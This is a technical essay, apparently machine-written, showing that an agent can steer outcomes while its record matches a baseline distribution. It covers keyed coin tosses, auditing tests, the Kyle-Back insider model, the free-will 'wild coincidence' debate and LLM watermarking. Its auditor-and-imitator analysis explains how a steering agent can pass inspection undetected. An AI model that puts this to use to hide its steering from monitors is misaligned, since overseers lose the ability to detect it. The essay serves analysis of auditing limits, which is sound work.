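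An agent can use the same trick to win majority votes. In a series of nine fair, independent tosses, heads wins the majority half the time. Copying one toss across the whole series doesn't change that. But if the agent produces five heads in nine out of every ten series and none in the tenth, heads wins 90% of the time. Heads still make up half of all tosses, because the agent wins most series by a single toss and loses every toss in the rest.

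An agent can also change the variance of the number of heads. Honest tosses give 2.5, and copying raises it to 25. Always reporting exactly five heads in random positions reduces it to zero, which would suit somebody who dislikes risk.

Checks on groups of episodes limit some of these gains. In *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues (2009) consider payoffs that depend on whether a weighted total of fair coin tosses passes a threshold, such as majorities and weighted votes. If every group of k tosses is exactly independent, the average payoff differs by at most ε from its value under fully independent tosses, however long the series is. Here k is roughly 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. Holding the shift to about one percentage point therefore requires groups of something like 10,000 tosses, and an earlier result they cite shows that much smaller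 groups aren't enough. The guarantee also limits only the absolute size of the shift, so it doesn't help if the event is as rare and as valuable as the lever.

### A private key used more than once

A system can produce these correlations without remembering what it did before. It only needs a persistent key, a private random number that it draws once and uses in every episode.

Suppose the key selects one of two coins with equal probability. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. The agent tosses the selected coin once in every episode. The tosses are independent to somebody who knows the key, but to anybody else, the first toss is fair and seeing it land heads makes the 70% coin more likely, which raises the probability of heads on the next toss. Two tosses agree 58% of the time, and ten tosses all land heads with a probability of about 1/71.

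A short calculation shows that some correlation is unavoidable. Let q be the probability of heads given the key, and p its average over keys, which matches the baseline. If the agent uses the same key and the same rule in two episodes, then

P(two heads) = average of q² = p² + variance of q

Honest tosses give p². The two are equal only if the variance is zero, which means that the key makes no difference.

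Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, prove a result of this kind for language models that use a secret key to hide a statistical mark in their text. They call a watermark "weakly distortion-free" if a single response, averaged over keys, has the original model's distribution, and "strongly distortion-free" if any number of responses together do. These are the single-episode match and the many-episode match. When keys repeat, they show, the only strongly distortion-free watermark is no watermark at all. (In the extreme case, a user who asks for a second answer gets the first one again. Experimenters have measured milder forms of this coupling between a model's responses.)

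The amount of correlation depends on how much the episodes repeat each other about the key. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, give an identity for the part of the total correlation that a common cause explains. If the episodes are independent once the key is known, that part is all of it:

total correlation = I(X₁;K) + … + I(Xₙ;K) − I(X₁,…,Xₙ;K)

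When the agent copies one toss, each of the ten reports carries one bit about the key, but all ten together still carry only one bit. The total correlation is the sum of the individual amounts minus the joint amount, which here is 9 bits. With the two bent coins, each toss carries 0.12 bits about the key and ten tosses together carry 0.68, so the total correlation is 0.51 bits.

If the agent uses a fresh part of the key each time, the separate amounts sum to the joint amount, and the total correlation is zero. An agent can therefore hold a key for years without making its episodes correlated. Puccetti and Wang show that a single random number can generate any joint distribution, including an independent one. For example, the odd-numbered decimal digits of a random number form one number and the even-numbered digits form another, and the two are independent. The episodes become correlated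 only if the agent reuses digits.

### Which tests find which patterns

For an auditor who already suspects a particular pattern, the total correlation is also the average number of bits of evidence in each complete series. At 1 bit per series, the odds in favour of the pattern double with each series. The table compares four patterns for ten tosses, assuming the agent starts afresh each series.

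| Pattern | Total correlation (bits) | Variance of the number of heads | Do pairs show it? | Series needed for odds of about 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss reported ten times | 9 | 25 | Yes | 1 |
| Ten heads in one series out of twelve | 1.47 | 2.5 | No | 5 |
| Always an even number of heads | 1 | 2.5 | No | 7 |
| A 30% or a 70% coin for each series | 0.51 | 6.1 | Yes | 13 |

Counting heads toss by toss misses all four patterns. Comparing pairs of tosses, or measuring the variance, finds the first and the last. A chart of how many series had no heads, one head, two heads and so on would find all four, but only because these patterns happen to affect the total number of heads.

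*On closeness to k-wise uniformity* (O'Donnell and Zhao, 2018) uses the fact that every group of up to k tosses is exactly fair and independent if and only if each such group has an even number of heads exactly half the time. Checking this for every group is therefore a complete test. Ten tosses have 1,023 non-empty groups. The agent who always reports an even total passes the check on 1,022 of them and fails it only on the group of all ten tosses.

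Checking for a group that is always even, or always odd, takes few series. After twenty honest series, the chance that any of the 1,023 groups looks like that is about 0.2%. If the pattern could be anything, the number of series needed grows with the square root of the number of possible strings, as it did for the auditor's daily logs. With a hundred tosses per series, that is about a million billion series.

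Nearly passing a check on pairs guarantees much less than passing it exactly. Suppose a series has 1,000 tosses and every pair has a correlation of 0.001. An auditor watching one particular pair would need on the order of a million series to detect the correlation. But there are about half a million pairs, and together their correlations double the variance of the number of heads, which the auditor could detect with about thirty series. O'Donnell and Zhao prove more generally that if no single toss or pair is biased by more than ε, a series of n tosses may still be at a distance of order nε from every distribution whose pairs are exactly independent.

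### Treating the whole series as one trajectory

A defender of the original claim can reply that the copying dispatcher's trajectory is the whole week, not a single day. The week doesn't match its baseline, so the theorem never implied that the copier was harmless. This reply is mathematically correct and also works for all the coin examples. It requires behaviour to match the baseline across many episodes rather than within a single one.

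Looking for correlations over longer periods leaves the observer with fewer samples. A log of 100 working days contains 100 samples of a day, 20 of a week, and one of a hundred-day trajectory. Pooling episodes may be the only way to detect steering, as it was with the suspiciously well-timed share options that some American companies granted their executives, but pooling the whole log leaves nothing to compare it with. If the one available series has an even number of heads, that only doubles the odds that the even-number agent produced it. Splitting the log into weeks gives more samples, but this assumes that the weeks are independent, which may be false because a dispatcher could copy last month's lists.

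An auditor can detect a correlation from a single long series if the pattern keeps recurring within it. Suppose each toss repeats the previous one 60% of the time. Each toss is still fair, but it carries an average of 0.029 bits of evidence for the pattern, so the odds reach 100 to 1 after about 230 tosses. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) describe Wald's test, which raises an alarm as soon as the data are 100 times as probable under the suspected pattern as under the baseline. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the auditor watches. They also construct tests for when the auditor suspects that each toss depends on the last but doesn't know how strongly.

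No test can catch every departure, though. In one of the paper's examples, the first coin has a different bias from all the later ones. The only evidence about the first coin's bias is a single toss, and later tosses add none.

The other drawback is that the baseline must now specify how episodes depend on each other when nothing is steering them. Roadworks might close the depot's north road for a week, which would make an honest dispatcher's days correlated. An auditor whose baseline treats days as independent will wrongly accuse that dispatcher, but a baseline that allows for unexplained runs of similar days could let the copier go undetected.

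If the baseline is a fair coin, a single series exposes the agent with two bent coins, at odds of 100 to 1, after about 64 tosses, because the proportion of heads settles near 30% or 70%. But if the baseline specifies only that the tosses are independent and the coin has some fixed, unknown bias, Ramdas and colleagues show that no test can tell the agent from an honest dispatcher from one series. A test whose false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every possible bias also flags the agent at most 5% of the time, because the agent's series always comes from one of those coins. Only several series, each with a freshly drawn key, would reveal that the bias changes, and the defender has just merged them into one.

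## A market model in which the match is exact

Unlike the examples so far, a well-known economic model includes an observer who adjusts to what the agent is doing. The observer knows that an informed trader is in the market, knows the trader's strategy, and moves the price against them. The observer's record still has exactly the distribution it would have if the informed trader did not trade, and the trader still makes money.

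Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) introduced the model, and Kerry Back formalised its continuous-time version in 1992. Three kinds of people trade a share. An insider knows what the share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers take the other side of every order and set the price, but they see only the total of the insider's and the noise traders' orders.

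The market makers are the observer, the running total of orders over a day is the trajectory, and noise trading alone is the baseline. The share's value is the hidden variable, and the insider's profit is the outcome.

### A single auction

Let the value v be normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. The noise traders' order u is independent of v and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The insider sees v but not u, and orders x shares (a negative x is a sale). The market makers see only y = x + u. They compete until their expected profit is zero, so the price equals the expected value of v given y.

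Kyle looks for an equilibrium, a pair of rules in which each side's rule is the right response to the other's. Suppose the price is p₀ + λy. Since u averages zero, the insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest at

x = (v − p₀) / (2λ)

The insider holds back because each extra share raises the price of all the others. Write this order as β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ). The market makers have to estimate v from y, and for normal variables the best estimate is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

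λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²)

Solving the two equations together gives β = σ_u/σ_v and λ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

The insider's order then has standard deviation σ_u, the same as the noise traders' order. The two orders are independent, so the insider's presence doubles the variance of total orders. The insider's expected profit given v is (v − p₀)²/(4λ), which averages σ_vσ_u/2 over all values of v.

Suppose the share's value has a mean of £100 and a standard deviation of £10, and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Each share ordered moves the price by half a penny. An insider who knows that the share is worth £110 buys 1,000 shares, expects to pay £105 for each, and so expects to make £5,000. This is also the insider's average profit over all possible values of the share.

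Total orders don't match noise trading. They diverge from it by 0.22 bits per auction, so an auditor who knew what to look for would reach odds of 100 to 1 against noise trading after about thirty auctions.

### Trading all day

Now suppose the market stays open from t = 0 to t = 1. The noise traders' running total of orders, B, follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any period is normally distributed and independent of the past, with variance proportional to the period's length. By the close, its standard deviation is σ_u, as before. The insider can now react to the noise traders' orders, because they can infer total orders so far from the price and subtract their own to find B.

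The formulas are simplest if one counts shares in thousands and measures value in tens of pounds above £100, so that σ_v and σ_u are both 1. Qiao and Zhang (2025), in *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem*, set out Back's equilibrium in such units. If Q is the running total of all orders, the market makers set the price equal to Q, and the insider buys at the rate

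(v − Q) / (1 − t)

The insider buys when the price is below the value and sells when it is above, trading more aggressively to close the gap as the end of the day approaches. Total orders therefore equal v exactly at the close. They follow a Brownian bridge, a Brownian path with a fixed end point.

The steering is obvious to somebody who knows v. Given v, total orders at time t have mean vt and variance t(1 − t). If the share is worth £110, total orders average 500 shares at midday, with a standard deviation of 500, and reach exactly 1,000 at the close. Noise trading alone would average zero at midday, with a standard deviation of 707.

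The market makers don't know v, so what they see is an average over all its possible values. Averaging adds the variance of the mean, t², to the variance around it:

t² + t(1 − t) = t

This is the variance of a Brownian motion. For two times s < t, the covariance is st + s(1 − t) = s, which also matches. Because all the variables are normal, their means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so total orders have exactly the same distribution as noise trading alone. Another way to see this is that a Brownian motion ends the day at a normally distributed point. Drawing that point in advance and then steering towards it produces the same distribution of paths.

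Li and Xing (2013), in *Asymptotic Glosten Milgrom Equilibrium*, call results of this kind the inconspicuous trade theorem. The insider sometimes offsets the noise traders' orders and sometimes adds to them, so the variance no longer doubles. If the value implies a closing total of 1,000 shares and the noise traders buy 700, the insider ends up with 300. In a single auction, the insider couldn't see the noise traders' order in time to do this.

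### Where the profit comes from

For each share bought, the insider gains v − Q. The insider's trades are the changes in Q minus the noise traders' trades, which are unpredictable and so contribute nothing on average. The expected profit is therefore the average of (v − Q) × ΔQ, added up over many small changes ΔQ. The terms with v add up to v times the closing total Q₁. For the others, use

Q × ΔQ = ½ [(Q + ΔQ)² − Q² − (ΔQ)²]

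Over the day, the differences of squares add up to Q₁². The squared changes add up to 1, the variance of a day's noise trading, because the insider trades too smoothly to affect them. This gives

expected profit given v = average of [vQ₁ − ½(Q₁² − 1)]

The insider's profit is highest, at (v² + 1)/2, when the closing total is Q₁ = v. Averaged over v, this profit is 1, or σ_vσ_u in the original units, which Kyle notes is "exactly double" the profit from a single auction. The extra profit comes from trading against the noise. An insider who knows the share is worth exactly £100 earns nothing in a single auction, but earns £5,000 on average over a day by selling whenever noise traders push the price up and buying whenever they push it down.

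In the formula, the term ½(Q₁² − 1) involves only total orders, and its average is zero when the match is exact. The average profit is then the average of vQ₁, which is the covariance between the hidden value and the closing total. This covariance is 0 for noise trading alone and 1 in equilibrium, the maximum for two variables with variance 1. The whole profit therefore comes from a correlation that the order record can't show, as in the game with the hidden bit.

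| | One auction | Trading all day |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise per 1,000 shares ordered | £5 | £10 |
| Standard deviation of total orders (noise alone: 1,000) | 1,414 | 1,000 |
| Divergence of total orders from noise trading (bits) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Correlation between value and closing total | 0.71 | 1 |
| Insider's expected profit | £5,000 | £10,000 |

In this calculation, the insider gains nothing by hiding, because given the pricing rule, every smooth path to the right closing total earns the same on average, even a conspicuous one. Çetin and Danilova (2016), in *Markovian Nash Equilibrium in Financial Markets with Asymmetric Information*, trace the match to the market makers instead. The market makers' price is always their best estimate of the value, so nobody with the same information can predict which way it will move. Since the price here equals total orders, total orders must be unpredictable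 too.

A general theorem in Çetin (2018), *Mathematics of Market Microstructure under Asymmetric Information*, makes this precise. If we estimate the insider's trading rate at each moment from past total orders, then subtracting the estimated trades from the total leaves a Brownian motion. In this equilibrium the market makers' best estimate of v is Q, so their estimate of the rate (v − Q)/(1 − t) is always zero, and total orders are themselves a Brownian motion.

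### Who pays, and why the price moves

The market makers break even, so the noise traders must lose what the insider gains. The noise traders' own orders move the price against them, raising it when they buy and lowering it when they sell. Over a day this costs them λσ_u² on average. With λ now equal to σ_v/σ_u, the cost is σ_vσ_u, or £10,000. If noise trading doubled, the insider would trade and earn twice as much, and prices would behave the same way. Kyle describes noise trading as "camouflage", and without it the insider would make no profit.

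Market makers change the price in response to orders that look exactly like noise because they already assume an insider is present, and under the insider's strategy a high total means a high value. By midday the order record carries half a bit of information about v, and with 1% of the day left it carries 3.3 bits. If the market makers ignored this information and kept the price at £100, an insider who knew that the share was worth £110 could buy without limit.

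Who pays for the insider's profit also depends on the baseline. If the insider did not trade but the market makers kept their pricing rule, the noise traders would still lose £10,000 a day, and the market makers would gain it. Relative to that baseline, the insider's profit comes from the market makers. If the market makers knew that the insider was absent, competition would hold the price at £100 and the noise traders would lose nothing on average.

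### Comparing the orders with the value

An auditor can detect that an insider was trading once the value becomes public. In this model the closing price equals the value exactly, so the announcement doesn't move it. With noise trading alone and the same pricing rule, the closing price would be within ten pence of the value on only about one day in 177. A single day's orders, compared with the announced value, are therefore strong evidence that somebody knew the value beforehand. Identifying that person would require separate records of each person's trades.

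A less well-informed insider is much harder to catch. Suppose the insider has only a noisy signal, whose correlation with the value is 0.1. An insider who doesn't mind risk treats the best estimate from the signal as the value, and the match remains exact. The expected profit falls to a tenth, or £1,000 a day. But the evidence in each day's joined record falls to 0.007 bits, so an auditor would need about 900 days to reach odds of 100 to 1.

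The timing of the announcement also matters. In Çetin's *Financial Equilibrium with Asymmetric Information and Random Horizon* (2016), the announcement comes at a random time that surprises even the insider. Total orders still have the same probability law as noise trading, but the price hasn't reached the value before the announcement, so it jumps when the news comes out. The auditor can no longer rely on the price matching the value at a single announcement and has to look for a correlation over many.

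### How much the match depends on the assumptions

Finding an equilibrium proves that an insider can match the baseline exactly and still profit, even when the observer makes the best possible use of the record. It isn't evidence that any real insider does this, and several of the assumptions are hard to satisfy.

The exact match requires market makers to be indifferent to risk. Çetin and Danilova study market makers who dislike holding large positions, and find an equilibrium in which total orders tend to drift back towards zero, so the match fails. They cite evidence of such drift from the New York and London stock exchanges and from currency markets. Kühn and Lorenz (2023), in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games*, say that the usual way of constructing an inconspicuous equilibrium doesn't work with risk-averse market makers.

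The insider must also be free to end the day with any number of shares. Choi, Kwon and Larsen (2022), in *Trading Constraints in Continuous-Time Kyle Models*, study an insider who must finish with a particular holding, chosen independently of the noise traders. An exact match is then impossible, because the closing total is that holding plus the noise traders' total, which has a larger variance than the noise traders' total alone. They find that total orders become positively correlated over time, and that the market makers can predict the insider's large final order.

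By contrast, the match can still be exact when the insider is risk-averse. Danilova (2016), in *Stock Market Insider Trading in Continuous Time with Imperfect Dynamic Information*, showed that a risk-neutral insider whose information changes during the day can trade undetected. Danilova and Lizhdvoy (2025), in *Risk aversion of insider and dynamic asymmetric information*, extend this to insiders with any degree of risk aversion, within a particular family of preferences and signals. Chhaibi, Ekren and Noh (2025), in *Solvability of the Gaussian Kyle Model with Imperfect Information and Risk Aversion*, obtain the match for a risk-averse insider who never learns the exact value, but in their equilibrium the market maker loses money on average, so someone would have to pay it to take part.

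Another difficulty is that the bridge strategy has no upper limit on how fast the insider trades near the close. Qiao and Zhang address this by studying an insider who stops shortly before the end, or earlier if total orders become extreme. They prove that this is approximately an equilibrium. The match still holds, because only noise traders are left after the insider stops. The insider loses little profit, because profit builds up at a constant average rate. An insider who stopped with 1% of the day left would still make £9,900 of the £10,000.

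Qiao and Zhang also allow for costs of trading fast, such as legal risk, and these can break the match. Suppose a share is worth either 0 or 1, and just before the close the market makers think 1 is 90% likely. With the cost function in Qiao and Zhang's example, an insider who knows the value is 1 buys at a rate of 0.10, and one who knows it is 0 sells at a rate of 0.67. Weighted by the market makers' probabilities, these rates average to net buying of about 0.02, so total orders have a predictable drift. Without the cost, the rates would be proportional to the price gaps of 0.1 and 0.9, and their weighted average would be zero. Qiao and Zhang prove that the equilibrium is unique when the trading period is short enough, so in that case no other equilibrium could restore the match.

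Real orders also come in whole shares and at separate moments. Li and Xing study orders of a fixed size for a share with several possible values. They construct an approximate equilibrium in which the insider gives up some profit to keep the match exact, and the profit given up approaches zero as the order size shrinks.

If trading takes place in separate auctions, the match is never exact. In the day's last auction, the insider has no later auction to save information for, so the problem is the same as in a single auction. Total orders in that auction have twice the variance of noise trading, however many auctions came before. Working backwards through Kyle's equations gives a daily divergence of 0.22 bits with one auction, 0.28 with two, and about 0.38 with a very large number. With a very large number, four-fifths of the divergence comes from the final three auctions. Their share of the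 day shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows, so the running total of orders still approaches a Brownian motion. But an auditor with a separate record of every auction would reach odds of 100 to 1 in about eighteen days.

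## The same dispute in philosophy: free choices that obey statistical laws

In the market model, total orders look like noise because the market makers keep adjusting the price until nobody with their information can predict the next order. Philosophers of free will have argued about a case that seems to have no such explanation. Suppose people's free choices are something over and above the physics of their brains, yet the events in their brains occur exactly as often as physics predicts. The choices would then agree with the physical predictions apparently by luck, since the two are independent.

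The dispute concerns agent-causal libertarianism, the view that people sometimes act freely and could not do so if earlier events determined their actions. On this view, the agent, a persisting thing, causes a free action, and this causation is not reducible to causation by events inside the agent, such as having a desire.

In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom, the view's best-known critic, considers a decision where moral reasons favour one option and self-interest favours the other equally strongly. He argues that if only events such as having those reasons can cause the decision, nothing settles which option is chosen, whereas an agent who caused the decision directly would settle it. He therefore accepts that the view is coherent, but thinks physics makes it improbable that such agents exist.

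Here the agent is the system, the physical events that make up actions are the trajectory, and the baseline is what physical laws would lead us to expect without any contribution from the agent. Statistical laws seem to leave the agent something to settle, whereas deterministic laws would not. Runyan explains the appeal of this idea in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*. If the nervous system is indeterministic, even a model containing every neural variable predicts behaviour only up to an error term, and what the agent does could be the missing variable.

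### The 32% example

Pereboom imagines a large class of possible actions, each with a physical component whose probability of occurring, given what came before, is about 0.32. Over many occasions, we should expect these components to occur about 32% of the time. But suppose the agent settles whether each one occurs, and could refrain every time, however strongly her reasons incline her to act. If she still chose these actions about 32% of the time, Pereboom says, it would be a wild coincidence, "a match of frequencies without an explanation".

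Runyan gives the example of a student called Ellie, who has a 32% chance of raising her hand whenever she could answer a question in class. By a standard statistical test, raising her hand anywhere from 25 to 39 times in 100 opportunities is consistent with that rate.

Chance alone would put Ellie in that range about 89% of the time. If we had no idea how often a free agent would raise her hand, and treated every total from 0 to 100 as equally likely, the probability that she would land in the range would be 15 in 101, or about 15%. One match is therefore only mild evidence against such an agent, at about six to one. But physics would presumably set rates for many kinds of action. If ten kinds all matched, and we had no reason to expect the matches to go together, the odds against such an agent would be about 60 million to one.

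An agent-causalist could say instead that free choices depart from the physical probabilities. Pereboom replies that we have no evidence of such departures. Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, answers that nobody can currently test for them, because nobody knows the physical probability of an ordinary human action.

Martinez also questions whether physics governs everything people do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a thousand-dollar bill blown across a square by the wind. Physicists can't predict where it will land, because they have no way to write down the force of the wind. Martinez concludes only that we should withhold judgement. I think the example supports even less than that, since the calculation would be just as hard if physics did fix where the bill lands. But if he is right, human actions may have no physical baseline, and free choices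 would then have nothing to match. The other replies accept the match and try to explain it.

### An agent inside the laws

Jordan Baker's reply develops a proposal by Randolph Clarke, in which every free action is caused by both the agent and an event involving the agent's reasons, and a law of nature ensures that the two act together. The 32% chance that Ellie raises her hand then already includes her contribution as an agent, so there is no separate rate that has to match it. She could still keep her hand down a hundred times in a row, but the probability of that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

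This removes the coincidence by including the agent in the baseline, much as an auditor would by estimating an honest dispatcher's behaviour from the suspect's own past logs. A match is then no evidence against the agent, but no record of frequencies could be evidence for her either. Martinez objects that known physical laws, such as Schrödinger's equation, don't mention agents. If the laws predict the same frequencies without agents, the frequencies give us no reason to add them. Clarke and Baker therefore need some other reason, such as the argument that only an agent could settle an evenly balanced decision.

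### Rates that move with the agent

Runyan denies that there has to be a fixed rate to match. Desires and motives grow or fade depending on what a person has just done, as appetite fades after a meal, and the probabilities of the person's actions change with them. If Ellie raises her hand three times in a row, she may lose interest and leave it down for the next two questions.

Part of this reply relies on short runs being weak evidence. Over five questions, with a 32% chance of raising her hand each time, Ellie passes Runyan's test if she raises it anywhere from zero to three times. But a longer run allows proportionally less variation. If the probability stayed at 32% and she raised her hand three times in every five questions, each group of five would pass, but she would raise it 60 times in 100, which is six standard deviations above the expected 32.

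Runyan can say that Ellie's earlier actions would have changed the probability by then. But an observer can still check probabilities that change. Suppose Ellie's chance of raising her hand is 20% just after she has raised it and 38% otherwise. She will still raise it about 32% of the time overall, and an observer can sort the occasions into those two groups and check the rate in each. However the probabilities change, the observer can add up the ones that applied on each occasion and compare the sum with the number of times she raised her hand. Pereboom can then ask why free choices should keep matching the probabilities as they change.

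The reply is much stronger if the physical probabilities follow the agent. Suppose that after n questions, on r of which Ellie raised her hand, the probability that she raises it next time is

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

The first question is a toss-up, and after that her own habits set the odds. Under this rule, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely at the start. An Ellie who freely settles on 32% therefore fits the law as well as one who settles on 60% or 90%. Nobody has to explain how she found the physical rate, because the physical rate adjusted to her. (Her choices would still have to come in a random-looking order. Strictly alternating between raising her hand and leaving it down would not fit.)

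Whether brains work like this is an empirical question. Runyan says that current neuroscience suggests the probabilities fluctuate with what a person does. Martinez points out that they seem to fluctuate in other animals too, so physical laws could probably explain the changes without free agents. That is a good reason not to treat the changes as evidence for free agents. But Runyan is defending a more modest claim, that if such agents existed, their conformity to the laws would not have to be a coincidence.

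### Does the coincidence have a probability?

Another reply, from Christopher Taggart, grants Pereboom almost everything, including that physical laws hold without exception and that agents could override them but never do. Taggart asks what justifies calling this combination improbable. Evidence for the laws doesn't justify it, because that evidence shows only that the frequencies hold. The judgement must rest on some prior sense of how many ways free agents could conform and how many ways they could deviate. People differ over which kind of agent is easier to imagine, and since there are infinitely many possibilities of both kinds, Taggart thinks neither side has the better case.

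Martinez answers that if laws that don't mention agents wholly govern the world, they already explain the frequencies, and explaining them by free agents contradicts that. This argument would show that agent causation is impossible in such a world, but it doesn't support the claim that a match between free choices and the frequencies would be *improbable*.

Taggart is right to distrust figures like the 15% above, which assumes that every total is equally likely. If we assume instead that every sequence of a hundred choices is equally likely, the figure is about 2%. We don't have to accept either assumption, but a weaker one is enough for Pereboom's argument.

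Suppose physics sets rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for five kinds of action, and an agent matches a rate if her own is within five percentage points of it. The five ranges don't overlap, so if we use any one probability distribution for her rate in all five cases, the probabilities of a match add up to at most 1 and average at most 20%. With fifty evenly spread rates and correspondingly narrower ranges, the average is at most 2%.

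This argument assumes only that our expectations about the agent's choices don't depend on the physical rate, which seems natural if the two are as independent as Pereboom says. It doesn't compare the sizes of infinite sets. The best objection is that the agent's reasons might link her choices to the physical rate. A student with good reasons to raise her hand probably has a high physical probability of doing so, and will probably also choose to. This would explain a rough match, but over 10,000 occasions, Runyan's test would require Ellie's rate to be within about 0.8 percentage points of 32%, and it's hard to see how her reasons alone could make her so precise.

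### What a statistical law leaves open

Müller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, concludes that Pereboom's argument is valid for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. The two kinds of law do leave an agent very different amounts of freedom. If deterministic laws fixed each of Ellie's hundred choices, only one sequence would match them. A 32% law allows any sequence, and roughly 2⁹⁰ are typical. She can't change how often she raises her hand very much, but she has about 90 bits of freedom over when she raises it.

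She might, for example, raise her hand exactly when she has something interesting to say. If that happens at random on 32% of occasions, her hand goes up at the rate physics predicts, and she has a reason every time. So her choices can match a statistical law even though she settles every one. But this doesn't explain why she has something interesting to say just as often as physics predicts her hand will rise. One would have to explain that too to answer Pereboom fully.

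Elizabeth Anscombe discussed a related problem in a 1971 lecture. If a quantum event with two equally likely results decided whether someone drank tea or coffee, that person would falsify a law of physics by giving up coffee for good. Anscombe replied that the same action need not have the same physical events behind it each time.

Suppose the two results are A and B, and the person's brain state varies at random from morning to morning, so that sometimes A leads to tea and sometimes B does. The person can then drink tea every day by bringing about whichever result leads to it, and A and B will still occur equally often. This even split occurs whatever the person prefers, for the same reason that an agent who copies a hidden random bit produces fair coin tosses.

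However, the laws of physics apply to the whole physical state, including the brain. An observer who also recorded the brain state would find that the result was always the one leading to tea, although its physical probability was only one half. Anscombe's reply therefore shows only that the agent's choices can leave the frequencies of A and B unchanged, because they would still change how often the agent gets tea.

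Anscombe illustrated her point with a glass box full of tiny coloured particles. Somebody keeps shaking the box, and the particles obey statistical laws, yet the word "Coca-Cola" is always legible on one side. In a 2022 computer simulation of how this might work, 125,000 particles swapped places at random with their neighbours. Left alone, they made 75.2% of the possible swaps. When an outside cause sorted them by colour, the figure fell to 65.1%. But when the cause built peace signs at changing places on the surface, the figure stayed at 75.2%, and the number of swaps at each position had much the same distribution as when the particles were left alone.

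The simulation shows that an outside cause can leave some statistics intact, but the match is far from complete. A randomly filled box would contain such a peace sign with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰, so someone who ignored the swaps and just looked at the box would have about 200 bits of evidence that the particles weren't moving at random.

### Hidden causes of mutations

The philosopher Elliott Sober has made a similar argument about evolution. Evolutionary theory is probabilistic, so it describes how often mutations occur without specifying everything that causes each one. Sober argues that the theory is therefore logically consistent with hidden causes of individual mutations, even a god's intervention.

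The biologist Jerry Coyne and the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse objected, mainly because one could add an undetectable cause to any probabilistic theory, including a theory of coin tosses, without giving anyone a reason to believe in it. Sober replied that he was making a claim about what evolutionary theory logically implies, not arguing that hidden causes exist. I think both sides are right, because hidden causes can be possible, as Sober says, without being plausible.

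What biologists record also affects what a hidden cause could do unnoticed. When they call mutations random, they mean that an organism's need for a mutation doesn't make it more likely. A cause that regularly supplied mutations when organisms needed them would create a correlation that experiments could detect. But if it intervened only a few times in the history of life, at moments that mattered, it might change that history without leaving a measurable correlation.

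### Possible matches and probable ones

Both disputes conflate two questions. The first is whether a system can steer and still match its baseline, and a single example is enough to show that it can. The second is how likely a system that steers is to match its baseline, which has no general answer because it depends on why the system behaves as it does.

Pereboom objects that if an agent's choices have no connection with the physical probabilities, a long and precise match between the two would be surprising, even though the laws permit it. But this objection doesn't apply to every agent that steers its behaviour. If somebody told Ellie about the 32%, she could keep to it on purpose, saving her raised hands for the questions she cared about. Her intention to match the baseline would then provide the explanation that Pereboom says free agents lack.

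Behaviour can also match a baseline for a reason other than imitation, as with the insider in the market model or the dispatcher whose friend is one of the coin-tossing inspectors.

This affects what an auditor can learn from a clean record. Suppose the auditor starts out 90% confident that a dispatcher is honest, with a 9% probability that he is a careless crook, who sends vans wherever suits him, and a 1% probability that he is an imitator, who steers but deliberately matches the baseline. Each month's log has a 90% chance of passing inspection if the dispatcher is honest or an imitator, and a 15% chance if he is a careless crook. After one clean month, the probability of a careless crook falls from 9% to 1.6%, and after six it is about one in 470,000. But the probability of an imitator rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, and stays there no matter how many clean months follow, because the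 honest dispatcher and the imitator pass equally often and the odds between them remain 90 to 1.

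## Experiments with watermarked text

Some companies already watermark text using systems that steer the output but are designed to match their baseline. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. A watermarking scheme replaces some of that randomness with numbers computed from a secret key, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the text. The best schemes keep the probability of each response exactly the same.

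Watermarked text is a good test of the claim because the experimenter knows the baseline, which is the model's own distribution, and can draw as many samples from it as needed by switching the watermark off. An episode is one response, the trajectory is its text, the hidden variable is the watermark key, and the outcome is a detector's score for the response.

### Choosing a word with a key

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised an early watermarking scheme at OpenAI in 2022. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he explains that a typical response is one point in a cloud of exponentially many possible responses, nearly all about equally good, which leaves "plenty of room to steer within that cloud".

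Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and the probabilities for its next word are 1/2 for "sunny", 1/4 for "cloudy" and 1/4 for "wet". Aaronson's method, the Gumbel-max decoder, chooses the next word in three steps.

1. It feeds the key and the last few tokens (the context) into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each word.
2. It raises each word's number to the power of one over that word's probability. Here it squares the number for "sunny" and raises the other two to the fourth power.
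3. It picks the word with the largest result.

If the numbers are 0.6 for "sunny", 0.8 for "cloudy" and 0.5 for "wet", the results are 0.36, 0.41 and 0.06, so the model writes "cloudy". In another context, the numbers might be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, giving 0.49, 0.41 and 0.01. The model then writes "sunny" even though "cloudy" has the larger number, because less likely words are raised to a higher power, which shrinks their results more.

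The handicap is exactly the right size. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its fourth power is below u with probability u^(1/4), which gives a probability density of ¼u^(−3/4) at u. For "cloudy" to win with a result of u, the results for "sunny" and "wet" must both be below u, and the probability of that is u^(1/2) × u^(1/4) = u^(3/4). Multiplying the two gives

¼u^(−3/4) × u^(3/4) = ¼

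for every u between 0 and 1, so "cloudy" wins a quarter of the time. The powers of u cancel for every word in any vocabulary, because the probabilities add up to 1.

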